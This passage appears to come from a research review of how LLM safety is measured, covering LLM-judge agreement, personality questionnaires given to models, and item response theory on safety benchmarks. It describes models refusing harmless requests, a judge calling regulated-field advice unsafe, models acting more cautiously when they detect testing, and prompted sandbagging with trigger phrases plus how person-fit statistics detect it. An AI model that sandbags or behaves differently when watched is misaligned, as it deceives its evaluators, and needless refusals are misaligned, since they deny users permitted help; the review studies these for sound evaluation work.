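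The gap more likely arises because the two statistics cover different comparisons. Exact match leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. A judge that seldom declares a tie would disagree with people on most of those. With three balanced labels, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 0.67, so much of the gap may be disagreement about ties. Norman and colleagues' advice to report a chance-corrected statistic is still sound, but it should be calculated on the same comparisons as exact match.

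### Agreeing and being wrong together

Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, any two agree on 68% of cases, and a majority vote is wrong on about 10%. If they all make the same errors, they agree on every case but the vote is wrong on 20%, so here the panel with higher agreement is less accurate.

Human coders who work alone can still share a misconception, but researchers can choose coders with different backgrounds. Running language models separately protects less against shared errors, because companies train their models on much of the same text and may train them on the output of one another's models.

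Zhao and colleagues found a bias shared by model judges from three companies. They took pairs of identical answers and added source labels and citations to one copy, but no new facts, so the correct verdict was a tie. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 preferred the copy with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. All three often said that copy was better supported or easier to verify. Even if the judges erred independently, a majority vote would choose the cited copy about two thirds of the time, more often than Claude or DeepSeek alone.

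Shared instructions can also produce agreement. Zhao and colleagues tried a strict prompt that told judges to declare a tie whenever two answers reached the same correct conclusion. They tested it on 100 pairs of answers, and both annotators thought 91 of those pairs had a clear winner. The judges picked the better answer only 2% to 15% of the time and nearly always declared a tie, so they agreed closely because they were all following the same flawed instruction.

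The psychosis study gives some evidence about errors on individual cases. If two judges' errors are unrelated among cases with the same correct label, the correlation between the judges equals the product of their correlations with the correct label. Kappa is close to a correlation when raters flag cases at similar rates, so multiplying the two judges' kappas against the correct label gives a rough prediction of the kappa between them.

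| Pair of judges | Kappa predicted from unrelated errors | Kappa reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Qwen | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Qwen and Kimi | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Gemini and Kimi | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Every pair agreed more than predicted, which suggests that the judges tended to make the same errors, or at least misread the same criteria. Errors in the human consensus could also produce this pattern, since the judges would agree with each other on cases where the people were wrong. The two human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. The majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.74, no better than Gemini alone, though the weaker judges may also have lowered it.

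Two runs of the same model are the least independent pair of raters. On JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers, Qwen 3 8B's verdicts agreed across runs with an alpha of 0.979. But swapping the order of the two answers it was comparing changed its verdict on 37% of the items, and its kappa with the correct labels was only 0.289.

### When people disagree about what is harmful

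Measuring kappa against a human label assumes each case has one correct label. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found a case where that assumption is doubtful. They asked six LLM judges whether a chatbot's answers were safe. Some answers responded to requests about violence, crime and similar harms, while others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, or made automated decisions about people.

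On the English answers about violence and crime, the judges' verdicts overlapped by 92%, with an alpha of 0.60. On the answers about advice and decisions, the overlap was 74% and alpha was −0.04. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that skewed labels can lower alpha, but still conclude that the judges are inconsistent measuring instruments.

With 74% overlap, about a quarter of the paired verdicts conflicted, so the skew can't be the whole explanation. Much of the conflict came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of these answers unsafe on the stated grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. Haiku may have been applying a stricter policy consistently. Human raters could hold the same view, and comparing more raters would not settle which policy is right. Whoever runs the test has to choose one and write it into the codebook.

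A benchmark with one label per case doesn't record this kind of dispute. If 60% of qualified people consider a reply harmful, the majority label is "harmful", and a judge that sides with the other 40% counts as wrong. Yet two qualified people chosen at random would agree only 52% of the time. Norman and colleagues cite work by Guerdan and colleagues (2025) on validating judges under this "rating indeterminacy".

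Norman and colleagues' results suggest that the type of label matters. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. On MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences, they ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa fell from 0.88 on JudgeBench to 0.49 on MT-Bench. The treatment of ties may explain part of that drop, but no judge can match preferences closely if the people who supplied them disagree.

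Zhao and colleagues first asked people to judge 100 pairs in which one answer was only slightly more specific, and at least one annotator chose "tie" for 96 of them. A judge that declares a tie on those pairs is behaving as people do, but it makes an error if it declares a tie on pairs with a clear winner. Researchers can make this distinction if they keep each person's label instead of only the majority's. They can then compare a judge's agreement with each person to the agreement between people.

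### What to report

The full table of counts (here 5, 10, 10 and 975) is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate every statistic in this section from it and see that the result depends on 25 transcripts. For each type of harm, reports should also give agreement separately for the harmful class (0.33 in this example) and the harmless class (0.99).

We can't tell from these numbers which rater is right. To find out, people with relevant expertise need to examine the evidence and agree on a label without knowing which rater gave which verdict. If they still disagree after discussing a case, the report should record the split. Reviewing the 25 flagged transcripts this way would show how many of each rater's alarms were correct.

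The adjudicators also need to check a random sample of the 975 transcripts that both raters passed, because any harm that both missed would be among them. If only 1% of those transcripts were harmful, both raters would have missed about ten cases, twice as many as they both flagged. Finding no harm in 299 randomly chosen passes would rule out a harmful share above 1% with 95% confidence.

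## Do personality and other human tests measure the same thing in a language model?

Instead of using raters, some researchers ask the model about itself, with questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people on personality, values, sexism or appetite for risk. They score the answers as they would a person's. Li and colleagues did this in 2022 for the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) tested nine models with seven instruments in Chinese and English. For most models, the format of the questions affects the scores more than any trait does, and the scores predict behaviour poorly. A low score for manipulativeness is therefore usually weak evidence that a model won't manipulate its users.

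### How a questionnaire earns its meaning

Psychologists start with a theory of a trait, write items that should reflect it, and try them on a sample of the people the test is for. They keep the items whose answers correlate with each other, check that the same person gets a similar score weeks later, and test whether the scores predict anything.

Cronbach's alpha (a different statistic from Krippendorff's) measures how well the answers hang together. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r̄*,

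$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

Ten test items with an average correlation of 0.3 have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81, and researchers usually accept 0.7 or more. But they can't tell from alpha why the answers are correlated.

Factor analysis looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Personality tests typically have five such groups in people, the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the simplest model, the answer to item *i* is

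$$X_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i,$$

where ξ is the trait, ν is the item's baseline, ε is noise and λ, the loading, shows how strongly the item reflects the trait. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if the same level of the trait produces the same distribution of answers in both. Only then does an equal score mean the same thing in each group. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings.

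Reverse-worded items show how invariance can fail. Suppose a dishonesty scale has two items, each answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing with the second item indicates honesty, so the scorer subtracts its answer from 6 before averaging the two.

| Respondent | "I would lie to get what I want" | "I tell the truth even when it costs me" | Dishonesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
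| Honest person | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Dishonest person | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Model that agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Model that disagrees with everything | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both models look average, although neither model's answers depended on the statements. If every item resembled the first, the agreeing model would look thoroughly dishonest and the other thoroughly honest. Alpha would be a perfect 1, because each model would answer every item the same way.

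Even in people, questionnaires predict behaviour less well than one might expect. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites long-term studies in which Big Five scores predicted mortality, divorce and occupational attainment. But it also cites Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), who found that self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait correlate only between about 0 and 0.20. A fair test of language models compares the correlation between their self-reports and behaviour with this human range.

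### The argument against human tests

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares testing a language model's personality to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

They argue first that a psychological test is tied to the population for which its designers fitted the questions and scoring, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. Language models don't belong to that population, so each question may reflect a trait more or less strongly in models than in people. The trait itself may not carry over either, because the Big Five summarise differences in how people think, feel and behave, which depend on having a body and a social life. A model's score therefore measures a human trait only if someone validates the test again on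 models. Without that evidence, they conclude, researchers should stop interpreting the scores as human traits and build tests for AI.

They also reject comparing average scores. In one human sample, average Big Five scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. A program that gives the same answer to every item can also average near 3, as in the table above.

Sühr and colleagues had GPT-4 take a Big Five personality test 100 times. In people, the test's item about being inventive has a loading of 0.60 on openness, which means the trait explains 36% of the variance in answers (0.60²). In GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only 6%. This is weak evidence that the item measures something different in GPT-4, because repeated runs of one model may differ only by random sampling, which would leave no variation in the trait for the item to measure. Eighteen of the 60 items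 got the same answer in every run.

A test might fail to measure human agreeableness in a language model and still predict how the model treats its users. A safety team could then use the score under another name. It would need evidence that the score predicts behaviour, rather than evidence of measurement invariance, which matters for claims about human traits.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

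Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item Big Five test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and compared the answers with those of about a million people. After flipping the scores on the reverse-worded items, they subtracted each respondent's average on those items from the average on the others. The difference was close to 0 for people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, which often agreed with opposite statements. GPT-4's difference was within the human range but larger than that of 89% of people.

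They then had each language model answer a second questionnaire as 100 invented characters. Alpha ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, which looks acceptable, but no language model reproduced the five factors. They also measured the fit of the human factor model, using an index on which 0.95 or more is acceptable. With one factor per trait, the fit was poor for both GPT-4 (0.78) and people (0.79). When they split each trait into three facets, as the test's designers had, the fit rose to 0.90 for people and fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. They couldn't formally test for invariance because that requires a factor model that fits both groups. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) likewise found that the factors in language models' answers were largely arbitrary and very different from people's.

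These models are now old, but much of the finding still holds. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, on a 300-item Big Five test that 20,993 people had taken. They treat each answer as a mixture of the trait, noise and a response bias, which is a lean towards one end of the scale whatever the item asks. If *R_f* and *R_r* are a respondent's average answers to forward and reverse-worded items before any flipping, and *m* is the midpoint of the scale,

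$$\text{trait} = m + \frac{R_f - R_r}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{R_f + R_r}{2} - m.$$

A model that averages 4.2 on forward items and 3.8 on reverse items has a trait estimate of 3.2 and a bias of 1. It would score 4.2 on the forward items alone and 2.2 (6 − 3.8) on the reverse items alone, so a researcher could make the same model look anxious or calm by choosing which items to use.

The correlation ρ between *R_f* and *R_r* is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences.

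| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward and reverse averages, five traits | −0.82 to −0.69 | 0.61 to 0.81 |
| Share of differences due to response bias | 9–16% | 81–90% |

These shares describe differences between models. If training had made every model equally agreeable, agreeableness would explain few of those differences even if each score was right. Such similarity can't explain the whole result, because the trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale.

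Meyer and colleagues then compared 29 scales and tasks, most of them about risk-taking. The fewer reverse-worded items a scale had, the more consistent the models looked (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). On scales with almost no reverse-worded items, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, while on balanced scales it was near zero or negative. Gambling tasks had the same problem, since a model that tends to pick option B can look like a risk-taker.

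More capable models answer forward and reverse items more consistently. On an index of how much a profile changes between the two, the ten proprietary models averaged 0.23 and the open ones 0.48, compared with 0.09 for the average person. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's. The direction of the bias has also changed since 2023. The three older models all leaned towards agreeing, but some newer ones lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so a trained habit of pleasing the user can't explain the bias.

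The order of the answer options also affects a model's answers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) found that 17 models answered fairly consistently when an item's wording or punctuation changed slightly, but much less consistently when the options were reversed to run from "agree" to "disagree". Reversing the options has little effect on people.

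### Playing a personality

The best-known evidence in favour of human tests is a 2025 study by Serapio-García and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Jung and colleagues summarise the study as showing that a personality test was reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. Meyer and colleagues add that the traits appeared to carry over into text the models wrote afterwards.

The two sets of results are compatible because only one comes from models playing characters. Serapio-García and colleagues put character descriptions in the prompt so that one model could stand in for a sample of people. Consistent scores under those conditions show that a model can play an extravert convincingly. That is useful to a company that wants a chatbot to sound warm, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has a personality of its own. Meyer and colleagues tested each model without a character, since that is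 how developers usually deploy it.

Giving a model a character can also change its self-reports more than its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used three kinds of prompt to make models agreeable. All three greatly raised self-reported agreeableness, but they had mostly small and inconsistent effects on sycophancy, measured by whether a model changed its answer to match the user's opinion.

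### What models report and what they do

Jung and colleagues paired each of three questionnaires with a task that people might give a chatbot. They compared sexism scores with gender stereotypes in reference letters, racism scores with the neighbourhoods a model recommended to Black and white users, and moral values with the model's advice on dilemmas. The questionnaires correlated with one another as theory predicts, but none matched behaviour in the tasks. For sexism and racism, some correlations with the task were negative, so the models with the least prejudiced answers tended to show more prejudice in the task. Counting stereotyped words is an imperfect measure of sexism, and 17 models from a few families are a small sample. Even so, a developer who relied on the questionnaires could have picked a model that showed more prejudice in the tasks.

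Han and colleagues compared 12 models' Big Five and self-regulation scores with their risk-taking in a card game, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. They measured honesty partly by whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Part of the analysis compares repeated runs of the same model, whose trait scores may differ mostly because of noise, so that part is a weak test of whether more agreeable models behave differently from less agreeable ones.

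*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ranks the values and traits of eight open models in two ways, from questionnaires and from the probabilities the models assign to replies to real questions. It uses 104 questions, each with five possible replies that earlier ratings by 681 people had linked to values and traits. Two questionnaires on the same values gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74 (0.77 for personality). The correlations between the questionnaire rankings and the reply-probability rankings were only 0.11 to 0.31.

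One explanation is that the items make the tested trait obvious. When Song and colleagues reworded the items to hide the trait better, the models' answers became less consistent. They also checked that the replies were related to the questionnaires, and found that people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they rated as similar to their own thinking. However, rating a reply is closer to filling in a questionnaire than writing a reply is.

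### Borrowing the methods without the traits

These failures might come from testing models for human traits. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the methods of test design but dropping the assumption that models share our traits. Researchers would identify a construct that explains how AI systems perform, write items for it, and then check the test's reliability and validity on AI systems. The paper cites a factor analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks that found three abilities: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A human construct may also need redefining for AI. "Emotional intelligence", for example, might cover recognising and responding to people's emotions but leave out awareness of one's own.

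Sühr and colleagues' position paper makes a similar proposal and lists open questions. Researchers haven't agreed whether a model counts as one individual or as a population of possible characters. They also don't know what a representative sample of models would be, since thousands of models descend from a few originals and new ones keep appearing. But unlike psychologists, they can change the subject or a question and test again without the subject remembering the first attempt.

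*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is a preregistered study that followed this approach. Its 300 items covered tendencies such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. About half of the items were reverse-worded, so a tendency to agree is a less likely explanation for these results. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a subset. The table gives the correlations across models.

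| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Guardedness, which includes caution and refusing ambiguous requests, matters most for safety. People and judges largely agreed on which models were guarded, but the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match those ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

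The average of 0.09 is within the range that Dang, King and Inzlicht reported for people, so models are not clearly worse on this measure. But decades of evidence show that human questionnaires predict important outcomes, and there is no such evidence so far for Contreras's test. Its scores also depend on the format. When Contreras replaced the statements with short scenarios about the same tendencies, the new ranking of the models was unrelated to the original ranking.

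*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) builds a 48-item test from patterns in models' answers to human questionnaires. One scale measures how readily a model claims a warm inner life, and the other measures how readily it claims distress, flaws or risky ambitions, such as wanting power. Scores were stable over eight months, with a correlation of 0.93.

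Plisiecki and colleagues also compared 67 pairs of open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Scores on the warmth scale rose in 62 pairs. The test as a whole failed metric invariance between the two stages, mainly because items on the distress scale had weaker loadings before post-training. Even a test made for models may therefore measure different things in different models. The comparison is imperfect because the models without post-training had to choose a number, while most of the post-trained models answered in a chat.

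A model's reassuring answers about itself may mean little, as the distress scale shows. The lowest-scoring quarter of models endorsed distress items at 0.19 on a 0-to-1 scale when answering as themselves, but at 0.47 when answering as a typical person. Plisiecki and colleagues think that training suppresses first-person claims of distress, and leave open whether it also changes behaviour. They recommend the test for auditing how models present themselves.

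### What would show that a score predicts unsafe behaviour?

A convincing study would fix the questionnaire and its scoring in advance, then test agents on tasks where they could do harm, for example by lying about their work or taking access they don't need. It would record what happened in the simulated system instead of relying on an LLM judge. In Contreras's data, self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so a study that used only LLM judges would have made the questionnaire look much better.

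The study would also need many models. With 25, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30 requires about 85 independent models, and models from one developer aren't independent. The score should predict better than simpler facts such as a model's size, its developer or how often it refuses requests.

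To separate behaviour from self-description, researchers could train one copy of a model only to describe itself as honest and another to act honestly in its work. If the first copy's questionnaire score improved but it lied as often as before, the score would be measuring what the model had learned to say about itself.

Jung, Han, Song, Contreras and their colleagues all looked for a link between models' self-reports and behaviour, but none found a dependable one for a trait that matters to safety. Their tasks were mild compared with sabotage or fraud by an agent. The most favourable result came from the largest Qwen model tested by Han and colleagues, where 82% of the links ran in the direction expected from people, significantly more than half. With 12 models, chance alone would produce at least one result that good about a quarter of the time. Fitz and colleagues (2025) report that shaping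 a model's personality changes its safety, but this doesn't show that a model's score without such shaping predicts what it will do.

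## Can exam statistics turn safety benchmarks into a measurement scale?

Questionnaires written for people are poor measures of language models, but researchers can use the statistics behind human tests without the questions. Item response theory (IRT), which is used to score tests such as the GRE, estimates from one set of answers how hard each question is and how able each test taker is. On safety benchmarks, it can reveal redundant items and pairs of benchmarks where models that score higher on one tend to score lower on the other. But its estimates depend on which models and items are included, and it can't show that a trait it finds is safety.

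### How one item measures a model

An ordinary benchmark score counts every item equally. The two-parameter logistic (2PL) form of IRT gives each item *j* a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, and gives each language model *m* a trait level θ. The probability that the model passes the item is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}.$$

On most safety benchmarks, passing means refusing a harmful request. Suppose two items both have a difficulty of 1 but differ in discrimination.

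| Model's trait level | Pass rate, discrimination 2 | Pass rate, discrimination 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

The first item separates the three models much better. Its Fisher information, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), is 1 for a model at trait level 1, while the second item's is 0.0625, so 16 items like the second would give as much information as the first. The first item's information is only 0.07 for a model at −1, which would nearly always fail it. The standard error of θ is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so 25 items that each have an information of 1 would give a standard error of about 0.2.

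Because the formula accounts for difficulty, two models can answer different items and still get comparable scores. But θ has no natural unit. Software usually scales it so that the models used for calibration average about 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. A θ of 1 therefore means about one standard deviation above their average, and calibrating on different models would change that meaning.

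### Assumptions that language models strain

The 2PL formula assumes that a single trait drives the answers (other versions allow a stated number of traits). It also assumes that answers are independent once the trait is known. If a benchmark has ten rewordings of one request, a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest, and counting them as ten separate pieces of evidence will make the estimate of the trait look more precise than it is. Each item must also have the same difficulty and discrimination for every group of test takers, and there must be enough test takers to estimate both.

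Human tests often have thousands of test takers. For two of its six benchmarks, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) had 29 language models and held back ten for testing. It used the other 19 to estimate two numbers for each of up to 11,435 items.

With so few models, an item can by chance separate the stronger models from the weaker ones perfectly. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, measured this effect by splitting its models into two halves, picking the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checking the same items in the other. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the items kept 38% of their discrimination. With priors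 that pull extreme estimates towards typical values, they kept 76%.

Even a long list of models may contain few independent test takers. The study's 192 models include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family, and two entries in the catalogue seem to be the same model under different names. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, as LLM judges do, so researchers learn less about an item from another version of Qwen than from an unrelated model.

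A model may also detect that it is being tested and answer more cautiously than it would for a user. θ would then describe its behaviour on tests rather than with users, and more data from such tests would not correct this.

### Eight benchmarks, three traits

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, truthfulness and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that look dangerous). They estimated one trait level per benchmark for each model, then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to see which benchmarks ranked models similarly.

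One factor explained 47% of the variance in these trait levels, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Each of the three factors is named after the benchmarks in its group.

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

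The refusal factor has the best support. Trait levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests. A developer who averages the three therefore combines scores that tend to move in opposite directions, because a model that refuses more of everything can gain on the first two and lose on the third.

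Reversing OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging makes the combined score much easier to estimate. With 25 well-chosen items, the correlation with the full ranking rises from 0.79 to 0.96. But a model then scores higher for refusing harmless requests. Although the reversed average measures strictness more coherently, it is a worse measure of what a developer wants, so refusals of harmful and harmless requests are better reported separately.

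The other two factors are each based on two benchmarks, and the third may partly reflect how the benchmarks were scored. The third is called "contextual harm", which is an odd name because one of its benchmarks, AdvBench, consists of plain harmful requests. AdvBench and the factor's other benchmark, Health-ORSC, are also the only two of the eight that the study scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in the reply. Models that word their refusals unusually could do badly on both. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would show whether the factor still appears.

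The benchmarks don't divide cleanly into groups either. The refusal and truthfulness factors are almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), yet AHB and TruthfulQA, one from each group, have a correlation of −0.56. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their factor names summarise patterns and are not validated constructs. Some of their criteria indicate two factors and others three, and they treat "at least two" as the firm result, which is enough to rule out a single safety score for this set of benchmarks.

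### How many items can a test leave out?

Adaptive testing chooses each item based on the model's previous answers. It starts with an estimate of θ, gives the model the most informative item at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. In a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Spagliardi and colleagues used this method on six safety benchmarks. On every benchmark where the short test could reach a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full one, it cut at least 80% of the items. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, it cut up to 99.9%, leaving about six. Fixed subsets, which are the same for every model, cut between 80% and 99.8%.

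Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptive items were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which is 97% to 99% fewer items than the full benchmarks use. Ten random items would shorten the tests just as much, so it is fairer to judge adaptive selection by how much it improves accuracy. Estimates from the adaptive items had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random ones. At 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For the average of all eight, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed, a random test needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones. Adaptive testing therefore roughly halved the length of that test, and most of the reported saving arises because the full benchmarks are far longer than a rough score requires.

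A short test is still valuable because a developer could run it after every change to a model instead of once before release. But it has the same faults as the long one. On WMDP, one of the benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues used, a model counts as "safe" when it gets a question about dangerous biology wrong. A model with a high "safety ability" there may simply know little biology, whether the test has six well-chosen questions or a thousand.

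Spagliardi and colleagues also report that IRT separates models whose ordinary scores bunch together at the top. On Anthropic's Red Team data, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their trait levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of that spread comes from the shape of IRT's curve, which stretches differences between scores near 1. Converting scores of 0.957 and 0.999 to log-odds gives 3.1 and 6.9, without any information about items. On 1,000 items, a score of 0.999 means one failure, and a second failure would lower the log-odds from 6.9 to 6.2. The large gaps between the safest models therefore depend on very few answers.

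### Catching a model that changes its behaviour

IRT also predicts which items a model should pass. If one model passes only the five easiest of ten items and another passes only the five hardest, their scores are equal, but the second pattern is very unlikely. Examiners use "person-fit" statistics to find such patterns, which can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one of these statistics to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately misrepresents itself on a test. The prompt told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models had to be this cautious on every item, some only on their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The threshold for flagging a model allowed false alarms on 10% of ordinary models.

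| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Weakest category | 90% |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every item | 35% |

Each percentage comes from about 30 runs. Person-fit misses most models that are cautious throughout, because they look like honest models with a higher θ. Comparing a model's θ with its earlier θ caught 84% of them, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. The comparison works only if the model behaved honestly when it was first measured, because a model that had always been cautious on tests would show no change.

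Like any detector of rare behaviour, person-fit can also raise many false alarms. If one model in 100 were sandbagging on its weakest category, about one alarm in 12 would be correct. The study tested only models that had followed an instruction in the prompt, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to hide its behaviour could be harder to catch.

The same data can reveal that a company has changed the model behind an online service. Comparing answers to 500 chosen items correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. How well this works depends on how the answers are judged. When the researchers repeated a test on the same service, a median of 2.8% of verdicts changed on Do-Not-Answer but 25% changed on TruthfulQA, where an answer counts as true if its similarity score passes a cut-off.

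### Does HarmBench measure one trait?

The 2PL fits above assume that each benchmark measures one thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to study. The paper therefore examined the fourth, HarmBench, using 81 models' answers to 398 items.

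HarmBench contains 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted several forms of IRT to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They compared the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of the actual outcome. A lower score is better, and predicting the overall pass rate of 67% for every answer would score about 0.63.

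| Form of IRT | Log-loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|
| One trait, 2PL | 0.470 |
| One trait, every item equally discriminating | 0.330 |
| One trait, 2PL plus a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 |
| Three named traits (direct, contextual, copyright), 2PL | 0.258 |
| Seven named traits (one per type of harm), 2PL | 0.255 |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 exaggerates the case for three traits, even though both rows use the same formula. The one-trait 2PL includes the equal-discrimination version as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well, but the published fit statistics imply that it fit much worse. The software probably failed to find the best one-trait 2PL.

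It is fairer to compare three traits with the best one-trait version, which scored 0.322. Using three traits instead raises the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right outcome from 72% to 77%. The gain appeared in all five random splits of the data. Three traits also did better when every item had equal discrimination, scoring 0.263 against 0.330 for one trait. The conclusion that one trait is too few therefore doesn't depend on the faulty fit.

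Copyright accounts for most of the difference. Whether a model recites a novel depends partly on whether it memorised the novel in training, so a model can pass the copyright items without refusing anything. The copyright trait correlated at 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two traits, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 versus 0.293), a difference of about one percentage point in the typical probability. For many purposes, a single score for the remaining 298 items would be a reasonable summary.

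### Equal scores, different developers

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if two groups pass it at different rates even when their members have the same trait level. For example, an arithmetic question about cricket might be harder for pupils from countries where nobody plays it than for other pupils who are equally good at arithmetic. A difference in average scores is not by itself DIF, because one group may really be better at arithmetic.

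Stewart and colleagues compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by trait level and compared the odds of passing within each band. Suppose that in one band six OpenAI models pass an item and two fail, while two Anthropic models pass and two fail. The odds are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 1 for Anthropic, a ratio of 3. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines such ratios across bands. With groups this small, a single answer can change the ratio a lot. If one of the two passing Anthropic models had failed instead, the ratio would be 9.

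To allow for chance, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of answers with no difference between developers and recorded the largest ratio in each. They flagged an item only if its ratio was more extreme than 95% of those maximums, which was true of 13 of the 398 items. When they instead matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one flag remained.

Matching models on a total score that mixes different kinds of items can cause items to be flagged. Suppose one developer's models are strict about copyright and lenient about contextual requests, and another's are the reverse. Models from the two developers can then reach the same total with different strengths, so many copyright items seem to favour the first developer and many contextual items the second. Matching models on their copyright score alone removes the apparent advantage on copyright items.

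The flags could also have vanished because the finer matching hid real differences. The narrower trait levels come from the same items that the test then examines, so they can absorb a developer's particular policy on, say, copyright. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and don't conclude that the developers' models behave alike. When they used a looser cut-off, judging each item on its own at the 5% level, 50 items still showed a difference after the finer matching, down from 94 before it. About 20 would be expected by chance, which also suggests that some real differences remain.

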